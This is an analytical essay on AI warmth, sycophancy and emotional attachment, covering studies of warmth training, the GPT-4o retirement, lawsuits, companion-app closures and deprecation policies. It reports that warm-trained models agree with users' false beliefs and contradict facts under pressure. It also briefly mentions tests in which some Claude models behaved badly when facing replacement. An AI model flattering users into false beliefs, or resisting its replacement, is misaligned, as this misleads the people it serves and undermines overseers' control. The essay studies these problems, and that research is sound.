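Short blind trials can't measure a bond that took months to form. Surge's evaluators spent an average of 53 minutes on each conversation, including labeling, and neither model had any history with them. Joan might pick GPT-5's answer to a stranger's question and still be distressed at losing GPT-4o. A better test for her would hide the models' names while she had her own conversations with them for several weeks, and would give both models the same stored profile.

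### Whether newer models became less empathetic

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Michael and Anastasia Keeman tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran 14 scripted conversations, each with ten user messages, on GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. The scripts covered situations such as grief, panic attacks and a lonely retiree who comes to depend on an AI. They ran each script five times per model, and an AI judge scored all 2,100 answers from 1 to 10 on six qualities. The table gives the average scores for three of these qualities.

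| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant, but those in crisis detection and advice safety were. The newer models were better at noticing that someone was in danger and slightly more willing to give advice that should come from a professional. In a script where a 17-year-old discloses self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 at the second and third messages, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In the script about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini did worse on advice safety, scoring 7.64 to GPT-4o's 9.68.

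If these results are right, a complaint that a new model is cold doesn't show that the model is worse at recognising feelings than the old one. A developer that restored the old model would also bring back its tendency to miss a crisis.

However, the study is weak evidence about the models people complained about. It tested GPT-5-mini through OpenAI's API, not the GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It also instructed every model to "be warm", which may have hidden differences in their usual manner. The empathy scores were close to the top of the scale, which limited how much they could differ between models. Michael Keeman's company sells the system that scored the models, and the Keemans did not compare its scores with those of human experts.

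The judge's definition of empathy covers recognising, validating and reflecting a person's feelings, but not the casual phrasing that Surge's evaluators noticed. A newer model could therefore recognise Joan's sadness just as well and still seem less friendly. The Keemans instead suggest that users remember GPT-4o's best moments because its answers varied more. Their empathy scores give this little support, because o4-mini's scores varied more than GPT-4o's. The Keemans reply that few people used o4-mini for personal conversation.

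A developer that receives such complaints should ask users for the answers they found cold. A change of tone may fix stiff wording. If Joan objects because the model took a remark about sleeping pills seriously, the developer should consider gentler wording but keep the substance of the response.

### What warmth training did to accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what else changes when a developer trains a model to be warmer. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 answers to sound warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning.

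The team asked the original and warm models the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average, with increases of 8.6 points for medical questions and 4.9 for general knowledge. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four sets of questions and presumably describes particular models or conditions.

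The increase in errors was larger when users disclosed something about themselves. When a question included a false belief, such as "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London," the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but only 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

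The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer that ran only those tests could have released the warm versions without noticing a problem.

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the examples' style, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Instructing models to be warm, without any training, had an effect similar to that of warmth training, but smaller and less consistent.

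### Whether warmth and accuracy have to conflict

The cold answers were also more concise and direct, so they differed from the warm ones in more than warmth. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added another comparison by training models on the original, unrewritten ChatGPT answers. They used 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and three models of about 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The table averages their results across the three models for the question sets that both teams used in full or in part.

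| Question set | Change after training on original answers | Change after training on warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| General knowledge | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| Medicine | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

Ordinary answers did about as much damage as warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage came mainly from the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual questions.

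The two studies may disagree because of model size. Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions of only their larger models, while Shi and colleagues used only small models, which may lose accuracy after almost any further training. Training a large model on the original answers would be the most direct way to settle the disagreement, but neither team did this.

In another experiment, Shi and colleagues trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions and came from similar sources. One version of the examples used warm answers throughout. The other matched the tone to the task: direct for mathematics, firm for false beliefs, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Training on the all-warm version changed accuracy on the three question sets in the table by no more than 3 points in any model, but practice on similar questions may have made up for some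 of the accuracy lost to warmth.

The uniformly warm models did become less honest. Their scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. The versions with matched tone scored higher in all three cases. The paper's title therefore understates the harm warmth can do. Warmth may not make a small model forget facts, but applying it everywhere seems to make a model more likely to contradict them under pressure.

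Matching the tone did not fix sycophancy either. On a test that forced models to choose between agreeing with a user and answering independently, the best of these versions answered independently less than 10% of the time.

Other training methods may reduce accuracy less. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes one that made models warmer and safer, although their general knowledge declined modestly. Warmth and accuracy therefore don't have to conflict as much as they did in the Ibrahim experiment, but a developer can't assume that changing a model's tone won't affect the content of its answers. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, recommends that any test of a new persona also check whether the model is accurate and whether it agrees with false beliefs, in the area where people will use it. For Joan's developer, that means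 testing with questions from people who are sad and hold false beliefs.

### Tone settings and routing at OpenAI

OpenAI has responded to complaints about coldness partly by letting users choose the tone. After GPT-5's launch, it introduced four preset personalities (Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd) and said all four met its internal standard for reducing sycophancy. By January 2026, users could choose a base style such as Friendly and adjust warmth and enthusiasm separately, according to OpenAI (2026). The company linked these changes to feedback from paying users who preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

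OpenAI has also changed the default tone. Its *Model Release Notes* describe a more conversational default in January 2026 and a more measured one in February. In March, an update reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…" at the end of answers. Like the hooks in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, such phrases can keep Joan reading without improving the answer.

Tone settings didn't apply to every reply. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models mid-conversation, and at first it sent sensitive exchanges to slower reasoning models. On 3 October OpenAI announced that GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, now handled these exchanges equally well. It began sending them to GPT-5 Instant whenever the user had selected automatic switching or a model that doesn't reason at length. A user who had chosen GPT-4o for its warmth could therefore get an answer from GPT-5 Instant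 when they were most upset.

ChatGPT told users which model was active if they asked. A visible notice would be better, because few people think to ask during a crisis, and those who don't may conclude that their usual model has become less warm. OpenAI has since retired both models from ChatGPT, and its release notes up to August 2026 don't describe how it routes sensitive conversations among their successors.

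OpenAI began treating emotional reliance as a safety risk in October 2025. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that the company trained its default model to discourage exclusive attachment. A test of this training also needs examples of healthy affection. Without them, a model could get a perfect score by discouraging all affection, even warm thanks.

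### Published rules on reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. The section requires the model to support a user's connection to the wider world, even if she sees the model as a companion. It also forbids any relationship that undermines her capacity or desire for relationships with people. OpenAI put the section at the "root" level, so neither users nor businesses that build on the model can override it.

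The section's examples show that a model may be affectionate but must not encourage exclusivity. If a user confesses romantic feelings, the model may answer warmly that this is fine as long as the feelings don't harm her relationships or make her withdraw from her life. It must not claim to feel a special connection too, or to see her in a way others never could. If she is thinking of giving up on her friends, it should acknowledge her frustration and ask whether she has told them how she feels.

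OpenAI last updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026, according to its release notes. The update clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and the notes list no change to the rule on real-world ties for adults. OpenAI also committed in *Our approach to the Model Spec* not to optimise for time on its service that doesn't benefit users. Outsiders would need data on both usage and benefit to check whether it keeps that commitment.

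Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is closer to the standard of considered preference because it accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for working code may not want to learn to write it. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about their having other good sources of support. The constitution also tells Claude to avoid flattery and white lies.

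OpenAI's rule sets a limit that applies whatever the user wants, while Anthropic's requires the model to judge what the user would want on reflection. Anthropic's approach can accommodate more kinds of relationship, but the model may have to make that judgement from a single conversation. Both documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, so a developer that copied either would still have to test its own model's behaviour.

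### A lonely user asks for a model that always agrees

After a quarrel with her sister, Joan writes in her settings, "Be much warmer, and always agree with me." The model's developer can accept part of this instruction rather than all or none of it, because it could mean several things.

| What Joan may want | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| Friendlier wording, more emojis, fewer lists | Joan |
| Sympathy without advice when she is venting | Joan, except in a crisis |
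| A one-sided pep talk when she asks for one | Joan |
| Agreement with false or unfair claims | The developer |
| Assurances that it understands her better than people do | The developer |
| A different response to signs of danger | The developer |

Joan is the best judge of which wording she likes, so the developer should let her choose it. But the developer shouldn't select the warmest setting for her, because in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer versions made people sadder to stop using them without measurably improving their lives.

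Much of what she wants may be a chance to complain without being corrected, which several of Surge's evaluators also wanted. The model can give her that chance without saying anything false. It can tell her that the quarrel sounds painful and offer no advice, without declaring that her sister was in the wrong.

Agreement about facts is different because it would make the model's answers useless to her. Suppose Joan is 60% sure that two medicines are safe to take together. A model that always agrees will confirm this whether or not it is true, so its answer should leave her at 60%. If a model agrees with 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, its agreement should raise her confidence to

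(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.87, or 87%.

The danger is that Joan will treat the first model's agreement as if it came from the second, and take the medicines.

Joan could object that she is an adult and asked for agreement knowingly. That is a good argument for allowing a pep talk before a job interview, because she knows as she reads it that the pep talk is one-sided. The argument is much weaker for a permanent setting, which would still apply weeks later when she asks about medicines and has forgotten turning it on. Her sister also has an interest, since Joan may act on the model's verdict about the quarrel.

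The developer should tell Joan which part of her instruction the model won't follow. The Model Spec similarly requires that a model not mislead the user by quietly applying a higher-level instruction that materially changes an answer. A short note beside the warmth control could explain that the setting changes the model's tone but not its judgement of what is true.

A warmth setting also shouldn't weaken the model's response to danger or let it encourage Joan to replace her friends. But the developer should check that the model doesn't treat every sad message as an emergency. If Joan mentions that she is lonely while asking about a dose, she still needs an answer. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, an unmodified Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, and it sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering.

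If Joan were under 18, the developer should let her settings control less of the model's behavior. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* puts teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and commits the company to encouraging offline relationships.

### Evidence that would change the answer

The developer should lower the maximum warmth if it makes the model less accurate for people like Joan. It can test this by asking the same questions at each setting, with and without a false belief and an expression of sadness. Detecting a small increase in errors takes many questions. If the normal error rate is 10% and each setting gets different questions, the developer would need about 1,800 questions per setting for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 13%. With 125 per setting, the number in Shi and colleagues' honesty test, it could reliably detect only a rise to about 23%. Using the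 same questions at both settings would reduce the number required.

Kirk and colleagues' results may not apply to people who ask for more warmth, so evidence about these users' wellbeing could justify loosening or tightening the limit. When users ask for the warmer setting, the developer could give it to a random half immediately and to the rest after eight weeks, then compare the two groups' loneliness and the time they spend with other people. If the first group is lonelier, the developer should restrict the setting. If the first group is doing better, the developer has a reason to offer the setting more prominently.

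The case against an always-agree setting depends partly on the assumption that people forget they are using it. The developer could test this with harmless factual claims and a clear label on every answer. If agreement from the labelled model raises people's confidence in false claims as much as agreement from the ordinary one, the label isn't working and the developer should keep refusing to offer the setting. If their confidence doesn't change, the developer could allow the setting for a single conversation at a time, though still not for medical questions or when a user shows signs of crisis.

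## Deciding whether and how to retire a model

Joan's developer still has to decide what to do with the old model, however well it sets the new one's warmth. Retirement is the end of ordinary access to a model, and deprecation is the earlier notice that access will end. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT twice, first without warning and then with about two weeks' notice.

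### GPT-4o from removal to retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. According to Wu, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy at the launch presentation. Lai recounts that thousands of people posted petitions and testimonials within hours. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

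OpenAI gave way almost at once, and on 8 August Altman announced that subscribers to the paid Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. He added that OpenAI would watch usage when deciding how long to offer old models. Altman also wrote that people's attachment to particular models seemed stronger than their attachment to earlier technologies, as Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports. He called it a mistake to have suddenly withdrawn models that users depended on in their workflows, an admission that did not cover people who used GPT-4o for company.

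On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with several other old models. It explained that it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users needed more time to move work such as creative ideation and preferred the model's style and warmth. OpenAI said it was retiring the model now because improvements shaped by those users' feedback were in place in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It wanted to concentrate on the models most people use.

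Users had six months between the restoration and the retirement, but they knew the end date for only the last 15 days. Anyone who took the restoration as permanent had no reason to prepare.

Programmers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT. Wu found that the newest fixed version available in August 2026 dated from November 2024. A user like Joan could therefore have used a version of GPT-4o, but not quite the one she had been talking to. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users had started building their own versions before the retirement.

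### Lawsuits over harm to users

Users' attachment to a model is a reason to keep it only if it is safe enough. On 6 November 2025 lawyers filed seven suits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too agreeable and psychologically manipulative. A Japanese register of corporate incidents, 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, lists the suits as ongoing in *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*.

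Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, British Columbia in September, and eight more US states on 14 October, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which also counts dozens of private cases. The eight states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. Their complaints share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), so they amount to one argument rather than eight independent findings.

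Private plaintiffs also filed new cases in October. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another, in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule their daughter followed to reduce her seizure medication. The allegations remain unproven, and OpenAI replied to the states that no system can be perfect and that it has built protections many rivals lack.

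Joan's affection for a model isn't evidence against a claim that it deepened someone else's delusion. The same trait could cause both, since the agreeableness that comforts Joan after a bad day might also confirm another user's belief that strangers are following him. A developer could try to fix that trait, but attached users may reject the repaired model too if it loses what they valued.

A developer can also restrict a model without retiring it. OpenAI kept offering GPT-4o to paying users for 14 weeks after the seven lawsuits, while sending some sensitive conversations to other models. Its retirement announcement didn't mention harm, so outsiders can't tell whether the lawsuits influenced the decision.

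The danger a model poses also affects how quickly to withdraw it, because a long notice period prolongs the risk. Platformer argues for at least several months' notice but makes an exception for catastrophic harm. Sudden removal can also harm people who turn to the model in a crisis, so a developer that has to withdraw a model overnight should offer those users human support from the same day.

### What the 0.1% figure measures

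OpenAI's figure measures a kind of revealed preference, since it counts people who chose GPT-4o when newer models were available. But OpenAI set the conditions of that choice, and most of those conditions lowered the figure.

Being the default had once inflated GPT-4o's usage. Now that it was no longer the default, users had to select it deliberately, and those who mildly preferred it could stay with the model ChatGPT gave them.

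Access also depended on the user's plan. One user in Lai's collection, who had lost a companion called Solace, wrote, "I am stuck on a teams account and have no access to 4o." It is unclear from the announcement whether "users" means everyone or only those who could select the model. If it means everyone and 5% of users had access, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access.

Some users might have stopped selecting GPT-4o because routing could send emotional conversations to another model anyway. The figure may therefore partly reflect OpenAI's own safety measure.

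ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. It had fewer daily users, so 0.1% of them was at most about 800,000 people. If it had 400 million daily users, 0.1% would be 400,000.

This is a ceiling for a single day, and more people may use the model over a week. If D people choose it on an average day, and each of them does so on m days a week, the weekly number is

people per week = 7D ÷ m.

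If 400,000 people use a model each day, and each user is active two days a week on average, then 1.4 million people use it each week. Someone who used GPT-4o only on Sunday evenings would be missing from the daily count six days a week.

### How a small share can carry a large loss

The 0.1% figure measures how many people chose the model, not how much each of them would lose. Suppose retirement costs each user of the old model L points of wellbeing, and everyone else gains g points because the developer can spend more on the new one. If s is the share who use the old model, retirement lowers total wellbeing when

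sL > (1 − s)g, or L > g(1 − s) ÷ s.

If the share s of users on the old model is 0.1%, retirement lowers the total only if each of them loses more than 999 times what each other user gains. That gain may be tiny. If it is 0.02 points on a 100-point scale, the threshold is a loss of about 20 points. With s unchanged, retirement would raise the total if users of the old model lost 10 points each, and lower it if they lost 40.

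Adding up points is also only one way to judge the result. A person could reasonably hold that no number of trivial improvements justifies causing someone severe grief.

The people who remain after six months are probably unusual too. Those who adapted easily have already moved, so the rest are likely to include many with the strongest bonds or the most specialised work. The average loss per person may therefore rise as the share of users who remain falls. A developer that waits for usage to shrink before retiring a model will harm fewer people, but it shouldn't assume that each of them will mind less.

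### What the protesters wanted

Lai coded 1,482 posts from only 381 accounts for practical dependence and attachment, and also tested whether losing the choice of model changed how people protested. Rights came up in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, compared with 14.9% of the others. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal.

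Lai suggests that being denied a choice turned private grievances into a campaign about rights. The evidence is weak. Someone who complains of losing a choice is already close to making a point about rights, and Lai's category of rights language includes talk of choice and consent. The most striking figure, that 51.6% of posts with words such as "forced" also claimed rights, comes from only 31 posts. Still, a developer could easily act on the suggestion by letting people decide when to switch during a transition.

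Of the 192 posts that expressed practical dependence, 93 (48%) also expressed attachment, compared with 27% of all posts. Many people who complained about lost work were also losing a model they were fond of, so better tools for moving their work would solve only part of their problem.

Wu's larger collection of posts runs from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu coded both people's reasons for keeping GPT-4o and what they asked for. The table gives shares of the 27,560 posts that contained a demand, and a post could contain more than one.

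| Demand | Share |
|---|---|
| Explanation and accountability from the company | 46% |
| Restored or continued access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| An end to routing and similar interventions | 21% |
| Control over which model they use | 20% |
| An end to stigma | 13% |
| Recognition of the rights and welfare of users or AI | 12% |
| A fair transition or an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Long-term preservation or independent use | 4% |
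| Compensation or other redress | 1% |

Only 19% of these posts asked for access and nothing else. A developer could meet several of the other demands and still retire the model, for example by explaining its decision and disclosing when it switches models.

The exact percentages are provisional. GPT-4o mini coded the posts. Wu compared its coding of reasons with one human researcher's on a sample of 200 posts and found moderate to good agreement, but has not yet run the same check on its coding of demands.

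*The GPT-4o Shock* compared 74 Japanese posts and 76 English ones from the first 48 hours after the removal. It found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The author, Hiroki Naito, attributes the gap to a greater emphasis on relationships in Japanese culture.

The study didn't test that explanation, and its method may have widened the gap. It assigned each post to a single category, so a grieving user's joke or insult might not have counted as attachment. The catch-all category, which included memes and in-jokes, held 32% of the English posts and 14% of the Japanese ones. The comparison still suggests that a developer shouldn't estimate attachment in one country from posts in another.

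None of these studies can show how common attachment is among a model's users, because they cover only people who chose to post. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's collection equal about 0.8% of 800,000 people. The rest may have been just as upset but silent, or may have used GPT-4o for routine tasks without becoming attached to it. The posts also end soon after the retirement, so they can't show how many protesters were content by the summer.

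### Grief after changes and closures

Studies of companion apps better show how much a person can lose. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) asked 120 users of the companion app Replika to imagine that various things had ceased to exist. The mourning they expected to feel averaged 64 out of 100 for Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. Replika's chief executive helped post the survey in the app's official communities, so it probably reached especially devoted users. People may also be poor at predicting their own grief.

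Users had already experienced a real loss in February 2023, when Replika removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority intervened. Many users described their companions as cold or changed. In Reddit communities about Replika, posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 before the change to 63 after it, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. About seven weeks after the change, the company let existing users go back to the earlier version.

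De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such an option helps. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update, and randomly varied whether it made the companion cold and whether users could return to the old version. The table shows how much users expected to mourn, on average.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |
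| Companion becomes cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to go back reduced mourning by about 12 points when the companion turned cold, but most of the loss remained. When nothing had changed, the option increased mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change. Developers should therefore offer a way back only when they have changed something users will notice.

In the last experiment, 302 users imagined an improvement to the companion. Expected mourning was 13.9 with no change, 21.4 when the companion became better at understanding language, and 40.0 when it also became able to love hundreds of other users at once. An upgrade can therefore feel like a small loss even when people agree that it is an upgrade, and like a much larger one if it affects the relationship.

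*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a later study in which De Freitas's team analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after the Replika change and the launch of GPT-5. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika communities and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT ones. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts also mentioned mental health.

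The ChatGPT figures reflect several causes. In the post that Willison reproduced, Altman admitted that a fault had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" on its first day, so some of the anger was about quality. Paying users also had GPT-4o back for most of the 30 days after the launch. The increase therefore doesn't measure how a lasting loss affects people. De Freitas also cautions that his team studied people's words and made no clinical assessments.

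### Endings that people can accept

In *Deletion, departure, death*, Banks (2024) collected written answers from 58 users of the companion app Soulmate in the days before and after it shut down permanently. Most described the loss as a death, literally or metaphorically, but a few were only disappointed, according to Syracuse University, where Banks works. Most coped by saving their companion's personality and recreating it on another service.

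That remedy suits people who think of a companion as a set of memories and traits, but it does little for someone who believes the companion can't be separated from one model, as the GPT-4o user who wrote about Rui did.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examines Reddit posts about many kinds of ending, from app closures to users' own decisions to quit. People who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure, but quitting could still hurt. One married man deleted an app because a roleplay was taking over his life, then wrote that he felt empty. People who decide to leave may be more ready to leave than people whose app closes, so the comparison doesn't prove that control eases the loss.

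Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found that people who thought a change was reversible could get stuck repeatedly trying to fix their companion. This seems to conflict with the experiment in which the option to go back reduced mourning, possibly because that option worked, while many of the Reddit users could only hope that their old companion was still there. If that explains the difference, a developer should either give people real access or tell them clearly that the model won't return. Restoring a model for an unspecified period, as OpenAI did in August 2025, gives people access but leaves them unsure how long they will have it.

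### Companions removed under China's 2026 rules

In China, companies removed a companion feature because of emotional dependence itself. New rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They forbid services from inducing emotional dependence or harming users' real relationships, and they ban virtual partners and relatives for minors. The same day, two of the country's largest AI services, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao, dropped the feature that let users create their own companions, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026).

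Qwen closed its companions immediately. Doubao gave users three months to move theirs to a sister app, Maoxiang, before deleting them on 15 October. Maoxiang continued to host companions, so the rules evidently allowed some of them.

The case of a user surnamed Chen shows why a regulator might act and why acting is difficult. She had created a companion modelled on her former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. Her use became an addiction and made her cling to the past. When the companion disappeared, she joined a rights group, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for a new version on another platform. She told Sixth Tone that she would gladly pay to have the original back.

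A Chinese news feature, 凤凰网's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026) ("My AI lover vanished this summer"), describes what happened to other users. One saw the notice on 3 July, 12 days before the closure. She couldn't transfer any of her 673 days of conversation with her character because someone else had created it, and the copy she built by hand talked incoherently. Another found out three days after the closure, when she opened the app to talk about a recent death in her family.

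The platform offered no bulk export, so users had to select messages one at a time. A researcher at Peking University released a free export tool three days before the closure, and some users reported that they had revived their companions.

The protest also shows how campaigning can distort what people say about attachment. Users filed nearly a thousand complaints, and many publicly denied any emotional dependence on their companions and said they were defending their digital intellectual property. In interviews, some of the same people described the companions as lovers. GPT-4o's defenders had a reason to emphasise their attachment, because it was an argument for bringing the model back, whereas for the Chinese users, admitting dependence would have supported the case for removal. Developers and regulators who read such posts need to consider which claims would help the writer's cause.

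Both reports rely on interviews with people who were upset enough to talk, so neither can show whether the closures left users as a whole lonelier, or whether some now see more of their friends.

### Anthropic's practice and the cost of old models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so Anthropic could run a retired model again if it keeps them. The promise protects against permanent loss, which would satisfy much of Cohen's argument for keeping valuable things, but it doesn't give users access to retired models.

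Before retiring a model, Anthropic interviews it about its development and use and records any preferences it expresses about future models, but doesn't promise to act on them. Its reasons for the interviews include the possibility that models have morally relevant experiences, and tests in which some Claude models behaved badly when they faced replacement. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users who valued particular models.

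In its support page *Adapting to new model personas after deprecations*, Anthropic advises users to compare the old and new models side by side as soon as they hear of a retirement, using the conversations that matter most to them. Users can also turn on memory, save a preferred style, and ask Claude to write instructions based on conversations they enjoyed. Anthropic concedes that these methods can't fully reproduce a model. Users also have to do this work themselves, and those who are distressed may be the least able to do it.

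Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it formally retired on 5 January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that all paying users of its chat service can still use the model and others can request it through the API. After Opus 3 expressed interest in sharing its reflections, Anthropic also gave it a newsletter for weekly essays.

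For a user attached to Opus 3, this is much milder than what happened to GPT-4o. But Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users and researchers, including its own staff, were especially fond of it. The company hasn't promised to do the same for other models, so someone equally attached to a less admired model might get only the support page.

Cost is the main argument against keeping every model available. Anthropic reports that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to the number of models served. If a company releases four models a year and keeps each for five years, it has to run 20 at once. Each takes up computing capacity even when few people use it, and needs staff to maintain its safeguards.

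Cost is a strong argument against keeping every model, but a much weaker one against keeping a particular model. Suppose it costs $2 million a month to keep one old model running. That is $5 per user if 400,000 people use it, which many would pay, but $500 per user if only 4,000 do. A model used by 0.1% of users could therefore be affordable for a service the size of ChatGPT but far too expensive for a small one. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the figures needed to calculate this for a real model.

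Charging the remaining users would cover the cost, but it could also mean profiting from a bond that the developer's training helped to create. A price that only covers costs would be easier to defend. Releasing the weights publicly would move the cost to users, but it would also let anyone remove the safeguards, and the developer couldn't undo the release. Release is therefore a poor choice for a model that people accuse of contributing to deaths.

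### A procedure for retiring a model

Suppose Joan's developer has found no urgent danger in the old model but can't afford to keep it for everyone. It should start with the people who chose the model in the past month, and estimate each person's practical reliance and emotional attachment separately rather than assign a single label, because the two often occur together. People who rely on the model for practical tasks need help converting prompts and checking results, while those who are attached to it need time, a clear end date and perhaps a chance to say goodbye. Lai's posts support the distinction, but no study cited here has tested whether sorting users this way reduces distress or lost work.

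Next, the developer should test the replacement with these same people. Blind comparisons of GPT-4o and GPT-5 used evaluators with no history with either model, so this step is also based on reasoning rather than direct evidence. Volunteers could compare the two models blind for several weeks, for the purposes that matter to them. They should rate both how good the new model's answers are and whether it could take the old one's place in their lives, because even an improvement can feel like a loss. The developer should look at how many people reject the replacement as well as the average rating, since a 15% rejection rate among 400,000 users would be 60,000 people.

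If most rejections concern a fault the developer can fix, such as stiff wording or lost memories, the developer should fix it before announcing a retirement date. If people reject the new model because it won't agree with false claims, the developer should keep that behavior and go ahead with the retirement.

The notice period has to be long enough for people to try the replacement, move their work and get used to the idea. Two weeks is too short for a trial of several weeks, and a user could spend all of it ill or in a family crisis. Three months seems a sensible minimum when the model poses no urgent danger. That figure and Platformer's call for several months both rest on argument, since none of the studies compares notice periods. *The GPT-4o Shock* recommends keeping both models available for a short period, but didn't test this.

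The retirement date should be firm, and the developer should announce it both by email and in the app. During the notice period, users should be able to choose the day they switch and to return to the old model until the deadline. This gives them some of the control that people had when they ended a relationship with a companion themselves.

Everyone should be able to export their full conversations in one step, in a format that people and other software can read. The evidence is descriptive. Most of Banks's participants recreated their companions elsewhere, and some Chinese users succeeded in doing so while others failed. No experiment has compared people who could export their conversations with people who couldn't. The export should include any description of the companion's character that the user wrote or the service stored. For a shared character, the developer should let each user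 keep their own side of the history, even if someone else created the character.

Limited access after retirement has slightly better support. De Freitas and colleagues found that an option to go back reduced how much people expected to mourn, but they tested it only in an imagined scenario. Anthropic's arrangement for Opus 3 shows that limited access is practical, though the company hasn't published how users fared. The developer could restrict access to adults who already use the model, so that nobody new becomes attached to it and the group shrinks over time. It should commit in advance to how long access will last. Open-ended access would put Joan back in the position of GPT-4o's users in the autumn of 2025, who didn't know whether to prepare for losing the model.

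Finally, the developer should find out how the retirement affected users. A good way is to stagger it, so that a randomly chosen half of users lose access after three months and the rest after five. During the two months between, the developer can compare loneliness, sleep, work problems and time with other people in the two groups. All the users were going to lose the model anyway, so the comparison requires only some extra weeks of service. Randomly assigning people to keep or lose a product is an established method, used in the trial that blocked AI assistants, but none of the studies here has applied it to a model's retirement.

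The developer should send the surveys to people who have left the service as well as those who stayed, and continue them for at least six months, because early distress may fade. Before the first group loses access, the developer should write down which results would make it reverse the decision. For instance, if people in Joan's position are still markedly lonelier than those who kept the model after two months, it could postpone the second date and restore the first group's access.
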